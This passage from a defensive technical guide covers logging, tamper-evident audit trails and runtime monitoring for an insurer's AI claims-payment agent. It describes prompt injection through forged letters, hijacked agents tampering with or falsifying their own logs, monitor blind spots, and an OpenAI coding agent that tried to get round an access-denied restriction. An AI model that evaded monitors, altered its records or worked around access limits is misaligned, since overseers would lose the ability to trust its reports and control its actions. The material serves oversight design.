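The insurer can record events inside the agent's program, at a gateway (a server through which model and tool traffic passes), at the tool, or in the operating system.

| Place | What it captures best | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's program | Prompts, retrieved documents, work passed to other agents | Actions by other programs, and whatever an intruder inside the program suppresses |
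| Gateway | Which model answered, delays, errors, tool calls on that route | Planning, searches and tools inside the agent's program, and calls that take another route |
| Tool | The action itself and its outcome | What the agent had read, and attempts that never reached the tool |
| Operating system | Programs and connections, including ones nobody declared | The claim, the person and the rule behind a connection |

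Wang works for a company that sells a gateway, and still warns that a gateway alone doesn't give a complete agent trace.

Recording in the operating system has become easier. In October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of a tool that captures traces from running Linux programs without changes to their source code. It relies mainly on eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's core. The insurer could use the tool to discover that the agent's program had contacted a server missing from the program's own traces. On a confidential virtual machine, though, the recorder has to run inside the protected part, because the operator's software can't read the memory from outside. The hardware then attests to the recorder along with the other software, and the key service has to approve it too.

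How many actions each place records depends on how a company has connected its programs, so another company's percentage would be a poor guide. The insurer can measure its own coverage by comparing each set of records with a list that the agent doesn't control. Suppose the bank statement shows 1,000 payments for yesterday, the payment service recorded all of them, and the agent's program recorded 988. The program's coverage is 98.8%, and the 12 missing payments need an explanation. The program may have crashed before recording them, or they may have reached the payment service without going through the agent.

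An engineer can measure the overhead by running the same 1,000 test claims with recording on and off and comparing the times. The data is a light load, at about 37 kilobytes per second for the whole agent, or almost 300 kilobits. However, the insurer capped all traffic leaving the machines that hold its weights at 500 kilobits per second, and the records would use up most of that cap if the model server sent them as well. The agent's program should therefore record the prompts and replies from outside those machines.

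If the insurer can set up only one capture point at first, it should choose the payment service, because every payment passes through it. It should add the enforcement point and the agent's program next, since they can show why a payment happened.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weaker evidence

Suppose Ines asks the agent why it paid claim 4417, and it answers that the claim was open and the account matched the one on file. The model generated that answer from the text it was given. If a planted instruction had caused the payment, the instruction would still be in that text, and the attacker could have included a cover story for the model to repeat. The explanation can also be wrong without an attack. For example, an agent may report that it sent an email when the mail server returned an error.

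The code that moved the money writes the payment service's record, and the wording of a letter can't change what that code writes. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user, and the model's account of what it did warrants the same caution. Goli (2026) similarly says in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* that the policy layer, not the model, should record why an action was allowed.

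The insurer should still keep what the agent wrote. It is good evidence of what the model produced, and a remark such as "the customer has changed banks" can lead an investigator to the forged letter. But she shouldn't accept the remark as fact until a tool's record confirms it.

Tool records are also limited, because they can't show what a person meant. Surapani and colleagues separate proof that the holder of a key authorised an action from proof that a human understood and intended it. Signatures can prove authorisation, but proving understanding and intent remains an open problem. The review argues that more cryptography won't solve it, because a model's judgement comes between the request and the action. The closest the insurer can get to such proof is to keep Ines's request in her own words and, where a handler approved something, a copy of the screen the handler saw.

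### How much to keep

At 8 kilobytes per step, recording 400,000 steps a day takes 3.2 GB, or about 590 GB over six months. That is roughly the size of four copies of the insurer's model, and it fits on one ordinary disk.

The estimate assumes each step records only what is new. OpenTelemetry's field for the model's input holds the chat history the program sent, and a program usually resends the whole history with every call. If each of a claim's 40 steps is a model call that adds 8 KB to the history, the first call records 8 KB, the second 16 KB and the last 320 KB. The claim then takes 6.6 MB instead of 320 KB, and six months take about 12 terabytes. Storing each message once and referring to it by its hash afterwards brings the total back close to 590 GB.

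Many companies reduce volume by sampling, or keeping only some of the traces. This works well for finding out why a website is slow, because a slow page will turn up again, but a fraudulent payment may happen only once. If the insurer kept records of 1% of its claims and a fraud ring got forty payments through on separate claims, there would be a 33% chance that the records of at least one survived. Dropping individual steps is worse. If the insurer discarded 10% of steps at random, only about 1.5% of its 40-step claims would still have complete records.

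A program that decides at the start of a task whether to keep its trace has little information to use. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available then because they can affect sampling: the operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port. These five fields would be the same for a forged invoice and a genuine one. Deciding at the end is better, because the program can keep every trace that contains a refusal, an error or a payment. It may still discard the trace of an attack that nobody anticipated, if that trace resembles the others it discards.

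The insurer shouldn't sample at all, since a disk costs far less than one day of the agent's payments. If it needs to save space, it can delete the text early and keep the structured fields, which take perhaps 1 KB per step, or 146 GB a year. (Keeping customers' letters in a log has privacy costs as well, which are a separate reason to delete text early.)

### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with logs, and they apply only to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires such a system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, detect substantial changes to the system and monitor how it performs in use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months. Article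 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change these periods. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by Cuatrecasas, another law firm. For AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys, it is 2 August 2028.

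The insurer's agent is probably outside the high-risk category because Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but doesn't mention paying claims. If the insurer used the agent to set health premiums, the rules could apply, and the insurer would be both provider and deployer because it built the system for its own use. Surapani and colleagues note that a use listed in Annex III can fall outside the category if it is a narrow procedural or preparatory task that doesn't materially influence a decision, but never if the system profiles people.

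The Act requires traceability but does not specify how to achieve it. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, is meant to supply more detail. National standards bodies received a draft in 2025. The insurer should check for a final edition before writing the standard into a contract.

Six months is a reasonable minimum for an insurer that isn't bound by the Act. According to Goli, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June this year, and the agency responsible wasn't told until 10 September, 84 days later. An organisation that deleted its logs after a month would have had no logs of the incident left to examine. Insurance fraud can take even longer to surface, which is another reason to keep the structured fields for several years.

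### Rebuilding one payment from the logs

Few companies appear to be able to do any of this reliably. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and Strata, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Strata sells identity software, so it benefits from an alarming figure. The question is also strict, because a company that can trace its agents in nine systems out of ten counts among the other 72%. However, the answers are self-reported, and some companies may believe they can trace an action without ever having tried. Surapani and colleagues, who report the figure, qualify it with "if representative", and it supports only a tentative conclusion.

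The insurer can find out where it stands with a drill.

1. Someone picks a payment at random from yesterday's bank statement. Picking from the logs would be easier, but a payment that the logs had missed could never come up.
2. An investigator who didn't build the system gets the bank's payment number and nothing else. She may search the logs, but may not question the engineers, open the live claims system or rerun the agent.
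3. She writes down who asked, under whose authority, what the agent read, what it did, with what result and with which versions. Beside each answer she notes which component recorded it.
4. A colleague checks the answers against other evidence. Ines can confirm the request, the bank the amount, and the signed manifest the model's version.
5. Each blank or wrong answer goes to a named person with a date for repairing it.

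One success proves little, because even after 20 random payments in a row without a fault, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 faultless payments in a row, which a weekly drill would need almost six years to check. Once the investigators know the routine, the insurer should therefore automate the search for missing fields and keep the manual drill for answers that are present but wrong.

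The same drill works for emails and opened records, using the mail server's and the database's own lists instead of the bank statement. Every fourth draw should come from a task that is almost six months old, because deletion settings can remove old logs and retired encryption keys can make them unreadable, even when yesterday's logs still open.

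## Making the record hard to alter unnoticed

The drill works only if nobody has edited the logs. Suppose an intruder gets into the machine that runs the payment agent, sends 480 euros to his own account and then replaces his account number in the log with the one on file. An investigator who relies on that log will report a normal payment. A hijacked agent could make the same change. Pirch and colleagues report that most agents write their logs to a plain text file that other tools can overwrite. On three of the four agents they tested, an attacker was able to tamper with the log just by sending the agent messages.

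### A separate, append-only store

An append-only file accepts new lines at the end but no changes to old ones. Linux offers this as a file setting, but an administrator of the machine can switch it off. The insurer should therefore send every record, as soon as a program writes it, to storage in a separate cloud account with its own administrators. The agents' programs can submit records there but can't read, change or delete them. Some storage services can also lock files for a fixed period, during which even the account's administrators can't delete them.

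Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that a machine with a fast, reliable and permanent connection to a trusted machine can simply send it each log entry. The insurer can do this easily because it produces only 37 kilobytes of records per second. It must also decide what to do when the connection fails. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, holds back any action whose record it can't save. This rule is right for payments, although an outage at the log store would then stop them.

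The separate account keeps out an intruder on the agent's machine, but the people who run the log store could still alter the log. A customer who disputes a payment would have to trust the insurer that nobody had altered it. Hashes let outsiders check whether the log has been changed.

### A chain of three records

In a hash chain, each record includes a hash computed from its own content and the previous record's hash. A toy version starts with a hash of zero and computes each new hash by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the record's payment in euros and keeping the last three digits.

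| Record | Payment | Stored hash | Payment after tampering | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 480 | 480 | 480 |
| 2 | 350 | 710 | 950 | 310 |
| 3 | 200 | 170 | 200 | 370 |

If somebody changes the second payment to 950 euros, the recomputed hash is 310 and no longer matches the stored 710. If he replaces the 710 as well, the third record fails the check, so he has to rewrite every later hash. (The toy is easy to cheat, because a payment of 1,350 euros also gives 710. A real chain uses a function such as SHA-256, and nobody knows how to find a different record with the same hash.)

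The chain should cover a hash of each letter or prompt instead of the text itself. *aiAuthZ* works this way, so it can erase old content and still verify the chain.

Someone who controls the whole file can recompute a day's hashes in seconds. The new chain is consistent, so only a person who kept the old final hash, 170, can tell that it has changed. Someone who controls the file can also delete records from the end. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, explains that the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so a shortened log looks like one with fewer events. Someone outside the system therefore has to keep both the latest hash and the number of records.

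### Keys that change after every record

Computing the hashes with a secret key, as macaroons do, stops anyone without the key from recomputing them after changing a record. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain against five kinds of tampering, covering edits, deletion, reordering and forgery. It ran 100 trials of each kind, and the check caught all 500. But the simulated attacker never had the key and never cut off the end of the log. An intruder who takes over the logging machine gets the key, because the machine needs it to write the next record.

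Schneier and Kelsey proposed changing the key after every record. The machine starts with a secret key *A*₁ and gives a copy to a trusted machine elsewhere. After it writes record *j* with key *A*ⱼ, it computes *A*ⱼ₊₁ = hash(*A*ⱼ) and erases *A*ⱼ. An intruder who breaks in after record 250,000 finds only key 250,001. He can't reverse the hash to recover earlier keys, so he can't forge any earlier record. The trusted machine can compute each key from *A*₁ and check those records.

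This property is called forward security. It doesn't prevent deletion, and Schneier and Kelsey say that no cryptographic method can. But an intruder who deletes old records can't write valid replacements, so the trusted machine will detect the gap. Their design also encrypts each record with a key derived from *A*ⱼ, so the intruder can't read what the machine logged before the break-in. At least two other people seem to have independently thought of changing keys, according to a message from Kelsey quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006). Jason Holt later extended the idea to digital signatures.

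Machines can also protect each other's logs. If the payment service and the mail server regularly write each other's latest hash into their own logs, an intruder has to take over both to rewrite either log unnoticed.

### Proving that one record is among 400,000

Suppose the customer on claim 4417 wants proof that the insurer's log for that day contains her payment. With a chain, the insurer might have to give her a hash for every other record so that she can recompute the final hash. At 32 bytes each, those hashes could take up to 12.8 MB, which a Merkle tree reduces to 608 bytes.

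To build the tree, the insurer hashes every record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates this with four records, whose hashes are *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. Then *E* = hash(*A*, *B*), *F* = hash(*C*, *D*) and the root is hash(*E*, *F*). If the customer's payment is the third record, the insurer gives her that record along with *D* and *E*. She hashes the record to get *C*, combines it with *D* to get *F*, and combines *E* with *F* to get the root. If her result matches the root that the insurer published that day, her record was in the tree.

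Each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold and adds one hash to the proof. A log of 400,000 records needs 19 levels, since 18 hold only 262,144 records and 19 hold 524,288. The proof for one record is therefore 19 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 608 bytes, and the customer sees nobody else's records.

As a log grows, outsiders also need to know that its operator hasn't changed the older records. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, solved this with a history tree. To check the roots published at noon and in the evening, an auditor gets just enough hashes from the operator to recompute both. If the results match the published roots, the evening's log contains the noon records unchanged. For a log of 80 million events, a proof that one event was included took 3 KB, while a hash chain might need 800 MB. The prototype handled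 1,750 events per second on one processor core, more than 300 times the insurer's load. Crosby and Wallach stress that auditors have to request these proofs for tampering to be detected.

Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper published in 2013, applies similar proofs to the certificates that identify websites. Anyone can check its public logs, which now cover billions of certificates. *Right to History* (2026) uses the same approach for an agent's actions, with the log on the owner's computer.

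### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) combines several of these methods in a system for AI agents. The recorder encrypts the content of each event and stores it separately, then puts a hash of it into a short record. It links these records in a chain and builds a Merkle tree from each batch of 100. It then hashes the root of batch *t*'s tree, *M*ₜ, with the previous batch's result to get *R*ₜ = hash(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁), so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. It publishes the 32-byte *R*ₜ on a public blockchain.

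In simulated workloads of 10,000 events, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds, because the recorder also had to sign a blockchain transaction. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. For the insurer, that would mean a little over two minutes of processing and 96 MB of extra storage a day, on top of the 3.2 GB it already records.

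The researchers then tampered with a log at ten positions, including the last two, and measured how often each version of the system detected the tampering.

| Attack | Plain log | With a hash chain | With Merkle trees too | With published roots too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
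| Keep two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain did not detect edits to the final event, or its deletion, because no later record depended on it. An intruder may care most about that event, since it could be his own theft. The last row covers an operator who shows one history to the regulator and another to a customer. Each history is internally consistent, so the difference is exposed only by a root that both the regulator and the customer can see.

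These percentages mostly confirm that the code does what the mathematics predicts. They depend on the verifier having evidence the attacker can't change. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that detecting whether a log was cut short after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

### Blockchain or independent witness

The insurer could send its roots to a timestamping authority, a company that signs each one together with the time, or record them in a transparency log run by somebody else. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain is the only option that doesn't require both sides of a dispute to agree in advance on whom to trust. They accept that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that an authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have already agreed on one.

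They didn't test any alternative to a blockchain, so their results don't show that it detects anything an independent witness would miss. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which also proposes a blockchain, acknowledges that other methods may offer similar protection under different assumptions about trust. Whether or not the witness is a blockchain, it needs to be outside the operator's control.

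Cost isn't a strong objection either. Bindschaedler and colleagues project a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or about $9 a day for the insurer. On Ethereum itself, the insurer would pay roughly $27,500 a day.

The insurer already has an external auditor that its regulator accepts, so it should send a root to the auditor and to a timestamping authority every minute. A blockchain would be more useful in a dispute with a foreign garage that doesn't accept the auditor or the timestamping authority. In either case, a root is useless unless the insurer can still produce the record and its proof, and somebody has to notice if the roots stop arriving. Timestamps and blockchain transactions also rely on signatures, which need post-quantum replacements even though the hashes don't.

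### What an intact log can't prove

With one root a minute, up to about 280 records are not yet covered when an intruder breaks in. Keys that change over time prevent him from rewriting those records, and copies already in the separate store will survive. Without either protection, he could alter or remove the records without a trace. He also controls what the machine writes from then on, and Schneier and Kelsey concede that no security measure can protect entries written after the break-in.

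A program can also write false records without an intruder. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent aider a hash chain over its own log, then made it write false records. Aider left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in 14 others, and the chain verified in all 28. Ordinary faults can also make a record false. In 19 of 28 runs, the released version of SWE-agent, another coding agent, left out tool calls that its model had made. *Hearsay* also reports an audit of 16 agent frameworks, which found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the framework.

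Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal alterations. When researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, the AI reader that best told altered copies from originals flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. A panel of people did worse, flagging 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a log alone can't establish that it is complete. Suppose an agent's log lists two emails, both approved by a person. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and not recorded it. The log would be identical in either case, as would its signatures, hashes and published roots. Someone who reads only the log can't tell which happened, so they can't safely certify that a person approved every email. A draft IETF standard on agent identity requires tamper-evident audit records,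 but a company could meet that requirement and still be unable to show that its log is complete.

Proving a violation is easier than ruling one out. According to Zhao, a single authenticated email proves a violation if a complete list of approvals, kept by an independent party, has no approval for that email. To rule out violations, the insurer needs an independent record that would reveal every email the agent sent.

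### A second record, receipts and counters

Dai and colleagues built such a record using a separate process that logged all traffic between the agent's program and its model, every program started and every file changed. Comparing the two accounts in both directions exposed all 28 false records that the chain had accepted. In a later test, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The comparison is weaker on a tool's final output, because the program never sends that output back to the model.

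Whoever controls both records can still falsify them. In this experiment the model provider had its own copies of all 708 calls, and they matched the second record exactly. The insurer runs its own model and has no outside copy, so a different team should keep the second record.

When an agent's action reaches another company, that company can provide the evidence. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's call sign a receipt stating what it observed. The service then encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and enters it in a public transparency log. An intruder who controls the agent can't forge a receipt without the service's key. Each receipt takes up 467 bytes and needs about 0.45 milliseconds of processing, not counting the time to send it to the log.

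How far a receipt can be trusted depends on who signs it. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the program that runs the agent signs the receipts. The receipts can be used to detect when a model reports five results from a tool that returned three, but an intruder who controls the program can sign anything. The insurer's payment service is a better signer, and the insurer's bank is better still because it is independent. Figuera reports that no services have adopted his protocol, so for now the insurer can use signed receipts from its own services and compare them with the bank statement.

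A transparency log could also leave out receipts. If it returned only ten of twenty matching receipts, all ten would still verify. If the payment service numbers each agent's receipts, a sequence of 41, 42 and 44 shows that one is missing. The service has to do the numbering, because an agent hiding an action could number its other receipts without a gap. The service should also sign a statement of the latest number every few minutes, even when nothing has happened, because a missing final receipt leaves no gap. None of this reveals an action that never reached the service. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway to the tools on attested hardware, so that outsiders can at least check that nobody has disabled its recording code.

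The insurer can test the whole arrangement on copies of yesterday's log. An engineer changes one amount in the first copy and recomputes every later hash, then deletes the last 100 records from a second copy. The external auditor, using only the published roots and record counts, should reject both copies. The insurer can then make a test payment with the agent's recording switched off. Every hash will still verify, and only comparing the log with the payment service's receipts should reveal the missing record.

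## Monitoring agents while they run and acting on alerts

A tamper-evident log helps investigators, but if they don't open it until next week, the insurer's agent will have taken another 2.8 million steps. A monitor examines activity as it happens or soon afterwards and raises an alert when something looks wrong. It can be a fixed rule, a statistical test or another AI model. An alert doesn't stop the activity by itself, so the insurer also needs people or software with the authority to act on it.

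### From event to restart

Suppose a fraud ring sends the insurer forty false claims in one evening, each for 480 euros and with a different bank account. Every claim includes an invoice from the same garage and a letter saying that a surveyor has already inspected the car, so the agent doesn't ask for photographs. The enforcement point allows all forty payments because each is within the limits, so catching the fraud now depends on monitoring.

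1. **Collect.** Each program sends its records to the log store as it writes them, and the monitors read them there.
2. **Score.** A monitor rates how suspicious each step or claim looks.
3. **Alert.** When a score passes a threshold, the system sends an alert with the trace number and the reason. Open Security Architecture, a library of security designs, reproduces a US government control that has organisations decide in advance who receives these alerts.
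4. **Triage.** The analyst on duty decides whether the alert is real and how urgent it is. The response plan from Open Security Architecture has four priorities, from a critical attack in progress down to information only.
5. **Pause.** She puts the affected claims on hold or stops the agent.
6. **Revoke.** The token service refuses the agent new tokens, and the other services reject the tokens it already has.
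7. **Preserve evidence.** She saves the agent's working memory and temporary files before anyone repairs or restarts the machine.
8. **Resume.** Once someone has found and fixed the cause, the agent restarts on a few claims under closer watch.

Steps 5 to 7 overlap. If the analyst spent an hour copying files before pausing the agent, it would keep paying claims during that hour. If she wiped the machine before copying the files, she would lose the evidence. The level of monitoring should also change during an incident. FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity*, part of the US government's rules for cloud services, tells organisations to adjust monitoring whenever their risk changes. For example, after the first false claim, the insurer could lower the alert threshold for every claim with an invoice from the same garage.

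### Three monitors on the same fraud

A fixed rule detects a pattern that someone anticipated. The insurer might set an alert for the fifth invoice in one day from a garage that isn't on its list. This rule runs quickly and takes little compute, and an analyst can see immediately why it fired.

A second kind of monitor checks for departures from normal behaviour. Suppose the agent normally skips the photographs in 5% of claims. At 417 claims an hour, that is about 21 claims, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The forty false claims, spread evenly over an hour, would raise the count to 61. If the insurer sets the threshold at 39 claims, four standard deviations above normal, the alert comes after 38 minutes. The insurer has to decide in advance to count skipped photographs, but doesn't have to foresee a false garage.

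The third kind is a model that reads transcripts of the agent's prompts, replies and tool calls. In the first false claim, it could detect that the agent planned to ask for photographs and dropped the plan after reading the letter.

| Monitor | What sets it off | Paid before the alert | A likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Fifth invoice in a day from an unlisted garage | 4 claims, 1,920 euros | A hailstorm brings one small garage a week of genuine repairs |
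| Departure from normal | 39 claims without photographs in an hour | 25 claims, 12,000 euros | A new claim form collects the photographs earlier |
| Model that reads transcripts | A change of plan after the agent read a letter | 1 claim, 480 euros | A surveyor really did inspect the car |

The transcript model does best here, but it is the least predictable of the three. It can be misled by the same letter as the agent, and it costs far more to run. At 8 kilobytes a step, a claim's transcript comes to about 80,000 tokens. Reading each of the day's 10,000 claims once therefore takes 800 million tokens, or 400 euros a day at an assumed price of half a euro per million. Rereading the whole history after every step would cost about 8,200 euros a day, unless the monitor could reuse its earlier work. The insurer can compromise by having the model read each claim twice, just before a payment and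 when the claim closes.

Statistical monitors are particularly weak at detecting stolen identities. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that detection tools are usually tuned to normal behaviour and may not reveal an impostor until a confirmed anomaly appears. The insurer should run all three kinds of monitor and write a new fixed rule for each fraud that the other two kinds discover.

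### Four harmful steps among 400,000

Suppose four of the agent's 400,000 daily steps are harmful. A monitor detects 95% of harmful steps and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others.

- Real alerts: 4 × 0.95 = 3.8
- False alarms: 399,996 × 0.001 = 400
- Share of alerts that are real: 3.8 ÷ 403.8 = 0.9%

The insurer gets about 404 alerts a day, and fewer than four are real. The monitor wrongly flags only one ordinary step in a thousand, but there are 100,000 ordinary steps for every harmful one. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Checking all the alerts at ten minutes each would take about 67 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than eight people. With about 105 false alarms for every real case, some of those people would probably start closing alerts unread.

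Better detection hardly helps, because a monitor that caught every harmful step would add only one real alert every five days. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 steps. Four harmful steps a day is also a lot for a company this size. If there were four a month, the monitor would raise 3.8 real alerts and 12,000 false ones each month.

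Adding a second review stage cuts the alerts to a number the analyst can handle. The second reviewer can be slow and expensive because it checks 404 alerts instead of 400,000 steps. Suppose a larger model reads the full trace behind each alert and passes on 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. The analyst then gets about 23 cases, which take her four hours. But the two stages together detect 85.5% of harmful steps, compared with 95% for the first stage alone. The calculation assumes that the second model doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If a strange but genuine letter confuses both models, more false alarms will reach the analyst.

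Grouping alerts by claim saves the analyst work only if many alerts come from the same claims. 400 false alarms that fell at random would be spread over about 392 claims, leaving her almost as much to check as before. If one odd letter typically set off an alert at each of the eight steps that used it, she would have only 50 claims to check.

Judging each claim as a whole makes a bigger difference, because it gives the monitor only 10,000 chances to raise a false alarm. If the error rates stay the same and the four harmful steps are in four different claims, the monitor would raise, on average, 10 false alarms and 3.8 real ones.

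| What the analyst reviews | Cases a day | Real cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| Every alert on a step | 404 | 3.8 |
| Alerts on steps that a second model passes on | 23 | 3.4 |
| Alerts on whole claims | 14 | 3.8 |
| Alerts on whole claims that a second model passes on | 4 | 3.4 |

The last two rows make the method look better than it is. A forty-step claim has more in it that can look odd than a single step does, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is harder to reach. The result also comes only after the claim is finished and the money has been paid out. The insurer should therefore use narrow fixed rules to check individual payments, where speed matters most, and the transcript model to check whole claims.

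### How OpenAI and Anthropic watch their own agents

OpenAI disclosed in March 2026 how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. These agents can reach some company systems, including the code behind OpenAI's safeguards, and could in some cases try to change that code. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the monitor is a model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. It reads the whole conversation, including the agent's written reasoning and every tool call, then assigns a category and a severity. People see only the conversations it flags as suspicious.

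| Measure | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|
| Coverage | All but less than 0.1% of traffic |
| Delay | Within 30 minutes of the end of a conversation |
| Volume | Tens of millions of agent runs in five months |
| Alerts | About 1,000 of moderate severity, none from real conversations at the highest level |
| Missed cases | OpenAI can't yet measure the rate confidently on real traffic |

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can read properly. The count is a poor guide to false alarms, because many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own staff testing the system, and an even poorer one to missed cases. The monitor flagged every conversation that employees had reported separately, and others that nobody had reported, but employees can report only what they notice. It also scored perfectly in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI describes that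 test as easier than real work in several respects.

The unmonitored traffic comes mainly from custom or local setups, so it isn't a random sample and may well behave differently from the rest. The half-hour delay starts when a conversation ends, so if an agent works for six hours, a harmful step in its first minute might not be reviewed for six and a half hours. OpenAI wants to shorten the delay and may eventually check actions before they run.

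Most of the problems the monitor found came from agents being too eager to finish their tasks. One agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways round the restriction before it switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own standing instructions had encouraged this. Rewriting them made such cases rarer but didn't end them. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents had aims beyond their tasks. For the insurer, finding a badly worded instruction may be more useful than stopping any single payment, because the same instruction affects all 10,000 claims a day.

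Anthropic's production monitors rely partly on the model's internal activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports progress in translating that activity into readable text, but says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The insurer holds its model's weights, so it could try monitoring internal activity too. A company that rents a closed model would have to rely on the provider to do this.

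The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that newer models are becoming harder to oversee through their written reasoning. *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier report from the institute (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight is likely to change, including monitoring, audits before deployment and investigations after an incident. The insurer should therefore base its alerts on the agent's actions, as recorded by the payment service and mail server, and treat the written reasoning as a useful extra that may become less informative with each new model.

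An AI monitor may share the faults of the AI it watches. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests because there is so much data. The insurer has less data, but one person would still need roughly 35,000 hours to read the 3.2 GB its agent records in a day. It has to use a model, but it can choose one from a different developer than its agent's and have people read a random sample of the claims that raised no alert.

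### What US agencies recommended in October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. The agencies use "super intelligence" to mean AI, and their definition of an agent would cover the insurer's. They say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. Five of the ten deal with detection, response and recovery.

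| Stage | Practice | What the insurer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity | Run the three kinds of monitor |
| Detect | Validate and secure the monitors | Plant test events, and give the agent no access to the monitors |
| Respond | Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Save the agent's memory and suspend the deletion of logs |
| Respond | Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Pause at the enforcement point and revoke credentials |
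| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Repeat the attack on a test copy |

The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules without being instructed to. The agencies also want organisations to watch for near-misses. They count an action that follows a planted instruction as instructed, so by their definition prompt injection isn't the main cause of control incidents. The forty false claims would therefore be an ordinary fraud or security incident. It could be a control incident if the agent decided on its own to skip photographs that the insurer's rules required, in order to close claims faster. NSA (2026) gives examples that are easier to recognise, such as an agent that moves sensitive data to an unauthorised system.

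An analyst usually can't tell at first which kind of incident she has, but she has to stop the payments either way, so she shouldn't wait to find out. The distinction matters later, when the insurer decides whether to repair the agent or pursue whoever misled it.

Much of the advice on shutdown concerns preparation. The agencies want a written policy that sets a response for each defined scenario, and software that enforces it automatically. They also want clear severity criteria, regular drills, and mechanisms that can rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent. Johnson adds that the guidance recommends using monitoring tools outside the AI system and having company leaders take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks.

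Automatic enforcement and personal decisions by executives are hard to combine when an agent is paying out money at three in the morning. The insurer can let software or the analyst on duty pause the agent, because an unnecessary pause delays some claims but does little lasting damage. Only a senior manager who has read the analyst's report may restart it. According to Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, CISA's December guidance on intrusions by AI agents also calls for faster containment and advance authorisation.

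Johnson reads the October document as a warning against relying solely on AI to watch AI. The sentence he quotes in support is only about testing the controls with both people and AI systems, but that is good advice for monitors too.

More detailed guidance is still to come. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring, evidence collection and an update to NIST's general incident response guidelines among the areas for future work. It also calls for clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. The insurer downloaded its model and runs it alone, so for now it should assume that nobody else is monitoring the model.

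### Stopping the agent without losing the evidence

If a hijacked agent paid the 500-euro limit on every claim at its usual pace, it would pay out about 3,500 euros a minute. Pausing the agent after two minutes would limit the loss to about 7,000 euros, and pausing it after half an hour would limit the loss to about 104,000. Without a pause, the agent would stop after 72 minutes, when it reached its daily cap of 250,000 euros.

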